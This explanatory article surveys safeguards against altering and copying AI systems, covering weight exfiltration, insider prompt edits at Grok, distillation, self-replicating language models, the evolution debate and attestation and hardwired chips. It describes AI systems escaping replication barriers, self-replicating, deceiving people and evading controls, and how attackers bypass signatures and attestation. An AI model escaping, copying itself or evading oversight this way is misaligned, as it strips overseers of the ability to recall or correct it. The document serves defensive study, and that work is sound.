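# Making AI Systems Hard to Alter and Hard to Copy

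## What can be changed and what can be copied in an AI system

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that answers questions, writes code or carries out tasks on a computer consists of files and the chips that process them. Files are easy to edit and copy, so developers, governments and security researchers have worked on two kinds of safeguards. Safeguards against alteration keep a system as it was when somebody tested and approved it. Replication barriers prevent people, or the system itself, from making a working copy, or prevent a copy from running.

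An AI system includes more than a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, illustrates this with two OpenAI products. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. OpenAI can change ChatGPT substantially without changing any of its models, and a thief could steal a model without taking the rest of ChatGPT.

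### The layers of one assistant

A small assistant called Ada, described in *Measuring What Persists* (2026), illustrates the parts of an AI system well because different people hold them. Ada runs on Claude Sonnet, a model from Anthropic that Ada's builders do not modify. Ada differs from any other use of Claude in its documents and stored conversations, which a program feeds to the model at every call.

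The lowest layer is the hardware, which includes chips, servers and the network between them. Ada's builders use Claude over the internet, so the machines belong to Anthropic or to the cloud companies it works with, and only their staff can alter them. Nobody can copy a chip as they would a file, although chip designs are files and can leak.

The architecture is the fixed plan of a model's computation, including how many layers of artificial neurons it has and how they connect. Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer, which has a mechanism for focusing on the most relevant parts of the input. Engineers choose the architecture before training. Changing it afterwards usually requires at least some retraining, because training fits the learned numbers to a particular architecture. Someone can copy an architecture from a technical description or a modest amount of code.

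Those learned numbers are the weights. Each one sets the strength of a connection between two neurons, and together with the architecture they determine what the model computes. Normally only the developer can change them. Copying them means copying a large file. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters (the usual technical name for weights). At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

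An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without changing its original weights. Ada has no adapters. Anyone who can train on top of a model can make an adapter, and the file is easy to copy, but it is of little use without the weights it was trained for. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) puts adapters and weight changes in one layer because a new prompt changes the instruction, while new weights change what interprets it.

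The scaffold consists of the prompts, tools, memory and program code that turn the model into a working agent. Ada's scaffold includes a document called the Card, which contains one fixed sentence of identity and eleven values, each with a description of how it can go wrong. Ada's builders can rewrite the Card in a text editor and copy it just as easily. The design does not depend on Claude, so they could also use the same scaffold with another company's model, though the result might not behave like Ada.

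Most definitions place stored memory (in Ada's case, the record of earlier sessions) in the scaffold. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold, and split Σ into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) counts external memory among the tools, while Tallam gives it a separate layer. Treating memory separately is useful in practice because it changes through ordinary use, without anyone deciding to change the system. Ren and colleagues exclude the working notes that an agent discards when a task ends, and "change" here excludes them too.

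According to Ren and colleagues, changes to the scaffold are typically faster to make and easier to reverse than changes to the weights. But in a test by Tallam, restoring one layer of a system did not fully restore its behaviour. Tallam gave a small OpenAI model a self-description that favoured quick, decisive answers, let it build up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence, and then restored the original self-description. A second model scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style. The score rose from 2.0 to 7.0 after the edit and the memories, then fell to 5.4 after the restoration, so 68 per cent of the increase remained. The test used five tasks, and Tallam presents it as a narrow proof of concept. The memories also recorded real requests from users, so part of the remaining shift may be the assistant doing what its users had asked.

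### Training, fine-tuning and running

Training produces the weights. The model computes an output from an example (a forward pass). An algorithm then works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error (a backward pass) and adjusts the weights slightly. The main stage, pre-training, repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

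Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. A developer may show it worked examples from one field, such as a large collection of radiological images, or reward the outputs that people prefer and penalise the others. The weights change by the same mechanism as in the original training, but with far less data and computation. One variant, distillation, trains a model on the outputs of another so that it acquires the other's abilities. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Distillation can therefore be used to copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its file.

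Running a model, called inference, uses only forward passes. The computer turns the user's text into numbers, passes them through the layers to produce the next token (a word or a piece of one), and repeats this until the answer is complete. The weights don't change during inference. If an assistant seems to learn from its conversations, it is using its memory or the text in its current input, unless somebody has added a training step.

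The difference in cost follows from the arithmetic. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) gives the standard estimate:

training computation = (forward pass + backward pass) × number of passes

The forward and backward passes together take about three times as much computation as the forward pass alone, so training on one trillion tokens takes about as much as three trillion forward passes. Generating a thousand-token answer takes roughly a thousand forward passes. Training a large model can therefore occupy tens of thousands of chips at once, whereas *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 can run on 16 Nvidia H100 processors.

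A stolen copy of a model's weights is valuable because the thief avoids the cost of training. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, treats training as a fixed cost that yields a non-rival good: one more user of the weights takes nothing away from the others, and any number of copies can run without new training. The thief must still pay to run the model, and that cost is higher for models that reason at length before answering. Serving millions of customers also takes a great many chips, so a thief with sixteen processors would have the model's abilities but could not operate at its developer's scale.

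### Controls on use, on modification and on reproduction

Most safeguards that the public encounters restrict how a system is used, such as a model's refusal of certain requests, filters on its outputs, and a provider's vetting of customers. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) called these use controls and distinguished them from a second category, controls on modification and reproduction. Modification controls stop users from altering the system, and reproduction controls stop them from building another version of it.

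He argues that the first category depends on the second because users can otherwise get around even sound use controls. Suppose a developer builds a system with many safety features and then publishes everything, including the weights, the code and the training data. A user can retrain the model to add an ability that the developer deliberately left out, or repeat the original training with different data or an objective that no longer penalises unsafe behaviour. Vetting customers does not help either, since anyone who has reproduced the system can pass it on without vetting the recipients.

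A file of weights is information, which people can inspect, copy and share, and on a suitable computer it is also a tool. Shevlane doubted that a developer could make the tool safe by withholding some of the information. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose makers thought its output was often offensive. They released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found a substitute for the missing code online and had the full chatbot. Shevlane preferred that developers keep the file on their own servers and let users work with the tool over a network. The developer can then watch for misuse, withdraw a capability later, and fine-tune the model for a customer after checking the request. He conceded that some products, such as self-driving cars, cannot rely on a network connection and must store the model on board.

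The argument is strongest for users with skill and a motive. A removable safeguard still works on everyone who does not bother to remove it, which may be most users of a consumer product. Hosting does not prevent every form of reproduction either, since users can collect outputs for distillation. The query quotas that Shevlane suggested slow this down but do not rule it out.

### Four parties

Shevlane focused on the user. Three other parties may also change or copy a system, and a safeguard that stops one of them may not stop the others.

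Ren and colleagues distinguish two ways a system can change its own layers. It can generate experience or evaluations that a training procedure uses to produce new weights, or it can directly edit its prompts, memory, tools and control code. It might also try to start a copy of itself elsewhere, which researchers call autonomous replication.

Insiders can misuse their legitimate access or use it carelessly. In February 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added an instruction to the prompt of its chatbot Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to an xAI co-founder, the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation. Users found the instruction because xAI lets them view the prompt, and the company removed it. In May someone bypassed the existing review and altered the prompt again, after which Grok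 brought up "white genocide" in its answers. xAI promised to add checks and publish its prompts, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Neither change involved the weights. Insiders can also copy parts of an AI system. In January 2026 a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets, including chip designs and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

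An outside thief has no authorised access, so they must break in, recruit an insider or impersonate one. The usual target is the weights. Moving them off the computers authorised to hold them is called exfiltration.

A lawful recipient holds the weights with the developer's consent, most often because the developer has published them for anyone to download (an open-weight model). This party doesn't need to break in and runs the model on its own machines, so most ordinary security measures don't constrain it. The developer also can't recall the file. A single case can involve more than one party. *SIA* (2026) describes a self-improving system built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in which both the weights and the scaffold can be updated. Its builders are lawful recipients, and the system itself takes part in making the changes.

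Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, earlier grouped several of these concerns under the name "reimplementation security". They suggested, for instance, that the engineers of a very powerful system might run experiments and make changes without being able to read all of its source code. They also noted that a system that resists correction could use the same techniques to prevent any human from repairing it. A safeguard against change therefore has to specify who may still make changes.

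"Architectural immutability" has no settled meaning. *Countermind* (2025), a proposed security design for language models, uses "immutable" both for a core set of policies that is read-only for the AI and for logs that nobody can edit afterwards. Here, "immutability" means that a named party cannot change a named part of a system, and "architectural" means that the way the system is built prevents the change, rather than a company rule or the model's trained reluctance. The part may be any layer of the system, not only the architecture. Claude's weights are immutable in this sense for Ada's builders, who never hold the file, but not for Anthropic.

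Few safeguards go that far. A tamper-resistant part is hard to alter, and a tamper-evident one shows that somebody has altered it, as Grok's public prompt did. The table lists the main kind of safeguard for each layer and party. In the table, "change control" means that a change takes effect only after named people approve it, and "attestation" means a signed statement by hardware about the software and weights it is running.

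| Layer | The system itself | An insider | An outside thief | A lawful recipient of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | No administrator rights; limits on reaching other computers | Change control; restricted access to chip designs | Physical security; attestation | Weights that need a key held in trusted hardware |
| Architecture | Read-only model code | Code review; partial access to source code | Secrecy of the design | Obfuscation of the code, at most |
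| Weights | No write access; no route for sending the file out | Change control; approval by several people to read the file | Encryption; limits on outgoing data; query quotas against distillation | Tamper-resistant training; licence terms |
| Adapters | No permission to start training or load an adapter | Signed adapters; change control | Encryption; separate storage from the weights | Resistance to fine-tuning; licence terms |
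| Scaffold | Read-only prompts and control code | Change control; published prompts | Access controls; passwords kept out of prompts | None: the recipient writes its own |
| Stored memory | Logged writes; saved versions to restore | Access logs; approval for edits | Encryption; separate stores for each user | None: the recipient keeps its own |

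## Why limit change and copying at all

Three arguments support limits on change and copying, and they lead to different limits. The assurance argument is that a test result holds only for the system tested. The recall argument is that when a fault emerges after release, a developer can withdraw only the copies it can find. The evolutionary argument is that if systems multiply with small inherited differences, those best at spreading will become the most common, whatever their makers want.

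### The assurance argument

A developer tests a system before release and approves it based on the results. The tests sample the behaviour of one combination of weights, adapters, scaffold and memory. A change to any of these can change the behaviour, and nobody can yet reliably predict the effect by reading the weights or the prompt. After a change, the old results are at best weak evidence about the system now in use, so the developer has to test again.

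Small edits can have large effects, as the changes to Grok's prompt showed. Reversing an edit may not undo those effects, since most of the shift in Tallam's test remained after the restoration.

For this argument, tamper evidence and change control are enough without immutability, because a developer that can tell when a system has changed can test the new version before relying on it. Immutability is more useful where nobody can check for changes, such as on a customer's own machines.

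Keeping a system fixed does not improve the tests either. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels call the evaluation of complex AI systems "phenotypic", meaning that testers see what a system does without understanding how. They warn that such testing can miss rare catastrophic failures. Basic statistics supports this warning. If a system fails at rate p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, the highest failure rate compatible with n tests without a failure at 95 per cent confidence. Ten thousand such tests are therefore compatible with one failure in about 3,300 uses, or about 300 a day for a product used a million times a day. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, which they often don't.

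### The recall argument

Developers discover some faults only after release. To withdraw a faulty system completely, a developer must stop every running copy and delete every stored one. It can do this only if it knows where the copies are and either controls the machines that hold them or can get the machines' owners to cooperate. It will not know where unrecorded copies are, and people who have stolen a copy will not cooperate. A developer that wants to be able to recall a system must therefore limit or register copies before anything goes wrong.

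Recalling a model is harder than recalling a car. A car recall that reaches 99 per cent of the cars removes about 99 per cent of the hazard, because the remaining cars do not multiply, whereas one surviving model file is enough to replace all the deleted ones. If each of n holders independently deletes its copy with probability p, the chance that no copy survives is pⁿ. For p = 0.99, this is 37 per cent with a hundred holders and about 1 in 23,000 with a thousand. Infectious diseases are hard to eliminate for a similar reason. Philosopher Maarten Boudry's Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* points out that after centuries of effort people have eradicated only one, smallpox.

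A partial recall can still do a lot of good. If the large hosting companies stop offering a model, most of its users lose access, and anyone who has kept the file needs suitable hardware to run it. A partial recall fails mainly against determined users and systems that can copy themselves.

Recall can also conflict with immutability, because a developer must be able to alter something about deployed copies to repair them or switch them off. But unaltered copies are easier to recognise. Every exact copy of a file has the same hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, and changing one weight produces a different hash. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for agents that are both "signed and revocable", which would let a developer recognise an approved version and still withdraw it.

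### The evolutionary argument

Natural selection can act on things that are not alive. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for it: individuals in a population vary, some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates, and offspring resemble their parents in the traits responsible. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems meet all three. There are many of them, they differ in how well they do, and developers keep and copy the features of the successful ones. Lewontin's conditions assume reproduction, so listing it separately gives four (replication, variation, heredity and selection), and different safeguards remove different ones.

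A small advantage is enough. If variant A leaves 1 + s times as many copies per generation as variant B, then

ratio of A to B after t generations = starting ratio × (1 + s)ᵗ

A variant that starts out as one in a million and leaves 1 per cent more copies per generation than the others makes up half the population after about 1,400 generations. If a generation took an hour, that would be 58 days. The makers' intentions affect this result only if they change how many copies each variant leaves.

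The argument that the spread of AI systems is dangerous also depends on which traits help a system spread. Hendrycks expects these traits to be selfish. He thinks companies and governments under competitive pressure will adopt the most effective agents they can get, and that these agents will tend to deceive, seek power and have weak moral constraints. Altruism evolves among animals mostly where it benefits relatives or brings something in return, and he doubts that either will apply between humans and much more capable AI systems. This worry differs from the older one about a single badly trained system in a leading laboratory. Even if each developer aligned its system with its user's wishes, malicious agents and the combined effects of many systems would remain dangers.

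Hendrycks also claims that the risk is no longer speculative but "a question of degree", because AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. This is the weakest step in his argument, since dogs and wheat meet the same conditions.

### Breeding and going feral

Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive animals or kept them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich use this example in *The Selfish Machine?* to argue that selection need not produce selfishness and that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. A population is domesticated if humans decide which individuals reproduce, and it goes feral when it regains that control. By this criterion, today's AI models are domesticated. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed with other models in the wild and made slightly different copies of itself.

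They also argue that AI development resembles natural evolution less than Lewontin's minimal conditions suggest. In nature, variation is mostly small and random, and organisms usually inherit from one or two parents. AI developers redesign whole systems, foresee some of the effects and borrow ideas from their rivals. If highly capable systems eventually improved themselves, they would probably plan their changes too, so selection still wouldn't be blind.

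A domesticated AI system can still be dangerous. An army could select systems for lethality and keep full control over which ones it copied. Competition between companies might also favour traits that no company wants. Boudry and Friederich counter that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries because customers, regulators and courts punished failures. They concede that AI has a much wider range of uses and that its makers understand it less well. These differences matter because competition improves safety only where buyers or regulators can see the failures. Plane crashes are widely reported, but a buyer may not notice that an assistant gives subtly misleading advice.

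Müller, Steels and Szathmáry drew a very similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* (*PNAS*, April 2026). In their "breeder" scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In the "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. Müller and his colleagues expect an ecosystem to produce cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, because selfish replication leads to these behaviors even in very simple digital systems.

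*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives reasons to doubt that people can control AI systems as they have controlled the animals they breed. Farmers selected animals for traits that did not affect the farmers' ability to control them. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which also helps a system deceive people and evade their controls. A system also doesn't have to surpass human intelligence to be dangerous. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it manipulates the behaviour of mammals.

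Boudry responded in *PNAS* with a commentary condensed from his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but called the authors' view of how close it is "overstated". They replied in July, and he answered in *What Does AI Want?*.

One disagreement is about opacity. Müller and colleagues argue that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because breeders can test only outward behaviour. Boudry accepts this but notes that people bred dogs successfully for millennia without knowing any genetics. The comparison is less reassuring about rare failures, because a vicious dog is only one animal, whereas a hidden fault in a model is present in every copy. Older breeding also had accidents, and Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

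Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about deception. They think that a system able to deceive people gains leverage over them, which could help it acquire the ability to replicate with heritable variation. Boudry replies that a deployed language model gains nothing from deceiving anyone, because its future propagation does not depend on deception. In his view, what looks like deception is an imitation of human behaviour. He may be right that evolution has not produced this behaviour, but a system could still get past a replication barrier by imitating a deceptive human. Besides, which candidate model a developer releases does depend on how each behaves in tests.

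The rest of the exchange is about the burden of proof. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and want regulators to plan for the worst outcomes that experts consider possible, including the collapse of human society. Boudry objects that the principle doesn't account for what people lose by doing without a technology. His examples include opposition to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, and the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots that COVID-19 caused far more often. He accepts that a narrower rule might be justified for irreversible catastrophes.

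Despite these differences, they largely agree on replication barriers. The institute's summary calls for centralised and complete human control over the reproduction of AI systems, and Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. They differ mainly over how soon such a barrier will be needed and how long ordinary breeding will stay under control.

### Which conditions the safeguards remove

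Immutability removes variation among copies. If they all have the same weights, scaffold and starting memory, none has an inherited advantage, and s in the formula above is zero. Copies can still multiply, and different companies' products can still compete.

A limit on inherited change must cover everything one copy passes on to the next, because an agent with fixed weights could still give its descendants an altered prompt, a new tool or a set of memories. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) describes one way this might happen, which Müller and colleagues suggested. A language model could predict what it needs to survive and replicate, then find suitable code and incorporate it, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. If every new copy started from an approved state, individual agents could still learn, but their descendants would not inherit what they learned.

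A replication barrier stops a system from copying itself. Systems may still differ and change, but only people make new copies, so any remaining selection happens through people's choices. This is the breeder scenario, and the concerns raised about it in the *PNAS* paper apply here.

All four conditions are necessary, so removing any one completely would stop natural selection, but it would not prevent every kind of harm. A system that copies itself exactly can spread without evolving, as Boudry and Friederich say most computer viruses do. A system that cannot copy itself can still change for the worse.

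### Inherited copying errors in language models

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested the four conditions on models small enough to rebuild in every generation. Each model has a "genome", a text that serves as both a computer program and training data. When the program runs, it builds a new model and trains it to reproduce the text. The new model outputs the text one character at a time, and any mistakes become mutations in the next generation's genome. The models ran in a sandbox that stopped them from copying their parent's file.

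The simplest working genome was 1,791 bytes long and produced a model of about 1.2 million parameters. Hintze followed it for three generations and took 20 offspring from each model. In the three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 offspring were exact copies. Every mutation in the others was lethal because almost any change broke the program. One mutated offspring, for example, saved the new model under a name that the sandbox did not look for. Hintze then added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer ignores. In one descendant, "ever" had become "evs." in a comment. All 20 of its offspring inherited the error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those.

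To test the effect of selection, Hintze began with a model deliberately made bad at replicating, which copied itself exactly only about 5.5 per cent of the time. A hundred such models each received the same amount of computation per generation, and those that made more working copies had more descendants. After 16 generations, the rate of exact copying had risen to 92 per cent. Two mutations accounted for the improvement, and all 88 working models in the last generation had both. This was a single population, so luck may partly explain the speed of the change. In an earlier run, Hintze had selected for fast replication alone. One mutant that barely trained its model was chosen as the parent 99 times out of 100 in generation 17, but its offspring could not replicate and the population died out.

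Better copying also reduces the supply of mutations. Hintze explored this with another kind of replicator, which inherited its weights through a copying program that changed them at random. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. At the highest rate, most died out as harmful changes accumulated, but twelve survived because of an unexpected mutation that turned the instruction for altering the weights into a comment, making every later copy exact. These lineages could no longer evolve. Hintze then ran 80 more populations in which exact copies could not reproduce, and all of them died out.

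The result weakens one version of the evolutionary argument. An AI system that copies its own weight file makes an exact copy, so selection has no random errors to act on. Random changes to the weights also produced little improvement. On the simple task of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones, the average score of the working models rose only from 50 per cent to between 57 and 60 per cent. A large model could more plausibly evolve by copying its weights and then fine-tuning the copy on data that it also passes on and varies. Hintze discusses this possibility but did not test it.

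Some of the same experiments support the assurance argument. In one lineage with a text genome, Hintze selected only for performance on the block-catching task. The score reached 100 per cent after 107 steps, but meanwhile a mutation doubled the computation needed to make a copy. Another lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on selection. After 300 steps, 26 of them contained errors, and the model answered only 84 of the 100 questions correctly. A developer who tested such a lineage only on the selected task could miss changes elsewhere.

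Copying by distillation loses even more. Hintze distilled Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight language model from Alibaba, into a new model. After training on two billion tokens, which took about two days on one Nvidia H200, the new model beat chance on a set of benchmarks by only about a third as much as the original did. Testing the original would therefore be a poor way to learn about such a copy.

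### Does an imperfect barrier select for escape?

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that enable escape. The Centre compares this to antibiotic resistance. Among billions of bacteria, a few may carry a mutation that protects them from a drug. The drug kills the others, and the survivors pass the mutation on.

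An imperfect barrier selects for escape only if a large population keeps reproducing in contact with it and members of that population differ in their inherited ability to get past it. Exact copies of a system, for example, all have the same chance of getting out under the same circumstances. If that chance is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts would still produce one escape on average, so the barrier could fail without any evolution. The premise that imperfect barriers select for escape is therefore too strong as a general rule.

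Selection for escape can still arise in less obvious ways. Thieves learn from failed attempts, so their methods improve even if the file they are trying to steal never changes. Developers may also favour models that are better at finding weaknesses in software, because customers pay for that ability, and then rely on software to contain those models.

An imperfect barrier to copying can be enough if people can find and remove the copies that get through. Suppose each escaped copy makes R further copies on average before someone removes it. If R stays below 1, the escaped line dies out, and a single escape leads on average to 1/(1 − R) copies in total, or two when R = 0.5. But if copies can pass on changes, a descendant that hides better or copies itself faster may have an R above 1. Preventing inherited changes therefore makes an imperfect barrier more dependable.

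Nanotechnology researchers considered both kinds of safeguard long before there were capable AI systems. They worried about microscopic machines that could build copies of themselves from materials in the environment. In the 1990s the computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed a "broadcast architecture" in which the machines carry no plans of themselves. A central computer sends them each instruction, and they stop when the signal stops. A machine that escaped could not reproduce because it would not have the plans.

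An AI agent that uses a model over the internet has a similar dependence. Even if Ada's program were running on a thousand computers, every copy would still have to call Anthropic's servers unless it held its own weights.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, took up the idea in guidelines it first published in 2000. Under these guidelines, artificial replicators must not be able to reproduce in a natural, uncontrolled environment. If a device must carry its own blueprint, the blueprint should be encrypted so that any copying error scrambles it. With a suitable cipher, changing one bit of the encrypted text changes about half the bits in the decrypted block. A mutation then produces a useless machine instead of a slightly different one, so selection has no working variants to act on. Similarly, every error in the simplest genome in Hintze's experiments was fatal.

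Nobody has built the machines that Merkle and the Foresight Institute had in mind, so these designs have no record of success or failure. Encryption of this kind also protects only against accidental changes, because anyone with the key can decrypt the blueprint, edit it and encrypt it again. For an AI system, where most changes are deliberate or come from training, keeping the key away from the system would matter more than making random errors fatal.

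Biologists have measured how well a comparable barrier works. In 2015 two teams, led by George Church at Harvard and Farren Isaacs at Yale, reported in *Nature* that they had made strains of the bacterium *E. coli* dependent on amino acids that do not occur in nature. Without these amino acids, the bacteria cannot make certain essential proteins, so they die. Isaacs's team found no survivors among about 100 billion cells of its best strains. Church's team also found none, with a detection limit of about one in 450 billion. The US National Institutes of Health recommends a limit of one survivor per 100 million cells.

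The best strains did so well because several essential genes depended on the synthetic amino acid. If escaping each dependence takes a separate mutation with a one-in-a-million chance, the chance of a cell escaping two at once is one in a trillion. This calculation holds only if the failures are independent. A single mutation in the machinery that builds proteins could undo several dependencies together, just as one stolen administrator password could bypass several protections on a file of model weights.

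The escape rate may also be above zero even when a test finds no escapees. A 100,000-litre fermenter with a billion cells per millilitre would hold 10¹⁷ cells. At a rate just below the Harvard team's detection limit, about 200,000 of them could escape. AI developers have far fewer copies to contain, but they have no comparable measurement of how often their barriers fail. As long as a copied model can run on chips that anyone can buy or rent, they also lack an equivalent of the synthetic amino acid. To create one, they would have to make the weights unusable without something the copier cannot obtain, such as a key locked inside particular chips.

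## What stays fixed when the weights are fixed

The value of protecting an AI system's weights from change depends on how firmly the protection fixes them and on how much of the behaviour comes from other layers of the system.

### Four grades of fixity

A part of a system is write-protected if software denies a named party permission to change it. For example, an administrator can make a file of weights read-only, so that an agent running under an ordinary user account can load the file but not overwrite it. The administrator, or anyone who has stolen the administrator's password, can remove this protection with a single command.

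Tamper evidence reveals a change but doesn't prevent it, so it protects people only if someone checks before the altered system does damage.

A part is tamper-resistant if changing it takes a lot of money, time, computation or skill. Some security modules, for instance, erase their secret keys when someone opens the case. A claim of tamper resistance means little unless it includes an estimate of the attacker's resources, since a safeguard that stops a hobbyist may delay a government by only a day.

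A part is physically fixed if its content is built into a device's structure, so that no instruction sent to the device can change it. Most processors contain a small physically fixed program that runs first when the machine starts. Laboratories can still cut and join individual connections on a chip with a beam of ions, but rewriting billions of weights that way would be impractical.

These grades can be combined, and a part that is physically fixed may lack the other properties. For example, someone could replace a chip that has a model built into it, and the owner might not notice.

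### How a computer detects a changed model

The basic tool is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file. A common hash function, SHA-256, reads a file in blocks of 64 bytes and mixes each block into a running value of 256 bits. The value after the last block is the hash. Changing one bit anywhere in the file changes about half the bits of the hash. To find a different file with the same hash, an attacker would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ files, or roughly 10⁷⁷, which no computer could do. Hashing the 671 gigabytes of DeepSeek-R1 at two gigabytes per second would take less than six minutes.

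To check that a model has not been altered, an operator computes the hash of the file and compares it with the hash recorded when the developer approved the model. This works only if the recorded hash is genuine. An attacker who can replace a model on a download page can usually replace the hash listed next to it.

A digital signature addresses this problem. The developer creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it shares with everyone. It hashes the model file and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature belongs to that hash, but only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature for a different file. A model usually comes as several files, including one that defines how to split text into tokens, so the developer can list all their hashes in one document and sign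 that.

Anyone who steals the private key can sign anything. An old version with a known fault still has a valid signature, so an attacker could reinstall it unless the checking program rejects versions below a minimum number. An attacker who can alter the checking program can make it accept any file.

Secure boot protects the checking program by starting from something physically fixed. When the machine starts, the processor runs the program in its read-only memory. That program checks the bootloader's signature against a key that the manufacturer fixed in the hardware. The bootloader then checks the core of the operating system in the same way. If a signature is wrong, the machine stops. Secure boot normally ends with the operating system. To extend it to a model, an operator must have the operating system check the program that runs the model, and have that program check the weights.

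Secure boot tells the machine's owner little from a distance, and it tells a customer of a cloud service even less. Attestation gives them something to check. Before each component runs, the machine computes its hash and adds it to a protected register on a chip:

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the component)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. The final value depends on every component and on their order. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value without restarting the machine. To find out what is running, a customer sends the chip a random number. The chip signs this number together with the register's value, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The customer checks the signature using a certificate from the chip's manufacturer, then compares the register's value with the one that the approved software and weights should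 produce. The random number prevents an operator from replaying an answer from before a change.

Attestation covers only the components somebody chose to include, as they were when the machine measured them. Someone with enough access might alter the weights in memory after they are loaded, and a prompt that arrives later from another server may not be in the measurement. The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

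None of these methods can show that the approved model was good. A signature proves only that the holder of a key signed a particular file. If someone slips harmful examples into the training data and the developer does not notice, the developer will sign the resulting model, and it will pass every later check. If researchers discover a fault a year after release, the model will still pass, because its hash has not changed.

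### A model built into a chip

In February 2026 Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, announced the HC1, a chip that runs only one model, Meta's small open-weight Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. An ordinary AI chip loads weights from memory and can load a different model afterwards, but the HC1's weights are part of its circuit. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), they are stored in mask ROM, memory whose contents are set at the factory. Taalas co-founder Ljubisa Bajic told the site that one transistor can store four bits and do the multiplication that goes with them.

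No insider, thief or agent can rewrite these weights by sending commands to the chip. A different model needs a new chip, which Taalas says it can deliver in about two months. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers differ between models.

Taalas designed the HC1 for speed and low running costs rather than security. The company claims about 17,000 tokens per second for each user. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* compares this with about 230 on an Nvidia H200 and reports measuring almost 16,000 on Taalas's public chatbot. The wider performance comparisons came from Taalas, and heise online found no independent measurements.

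The chipmaker AMD announced an agreement to buy Taalas on 6 August (AMD, 2026), and has since completed the purchase, according to DQ Channels' *AMD acquires Taalas to sharpen its AI inference edge*. AMD plans to use Taalas's technology alongside its own general-purpose AI chips.

Larger models would need multiple hardwired chips. Taalas expects its next generation to hold up to 20 billion parameters per chip, so a trillion-parameter model would need about 50. The weights on each chip would still be physically fixed, but an operator could change part of the model by replacing one chip. A customer would therefore need evidence about all 50 chips and the software that connects them.

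### What the HC1 leaves open

The HC1 also contains SRAM, a fast memory that the chip can rewrite while it runs. Part of it holds the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text the model has already processed. Without some writable memory, the chip could not take in a new question.

Operators can change two other things that affect behaviour. *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic's announcement of the chip, describes a configurable context window, which lets operators set how much text the model takes into account at once. If an operator shortens the window and the software drops the oldest text to make room, the model may lose an instruction from the start of a conversation. The chip also supports low-rank adapters (LoRAs), a common kind of adapter.

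A layer of a language model multiplies a list of numbers, x, by a matrix of weights, W. A low-rank adapter adds the product of two much thinner matrices to W:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and so contains 16,777,216 numbers. In an adapter of rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each contains 65,536 numbers, so the adapter has 131,072, or 0.78 per cent as many as W.

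Nobody has to write to W in order to use the adapter. Multiplying out the formula gives

W′x = Wx + B(Ax)

A chip can therefore compute Wx in its fixed circuits, compute B(Ax) from numbers in rewritable memory, and add the two results. Taalas has kept the HC1's exact workings secret, but any hardwired chip that supports such adapters has to do something equivalent.

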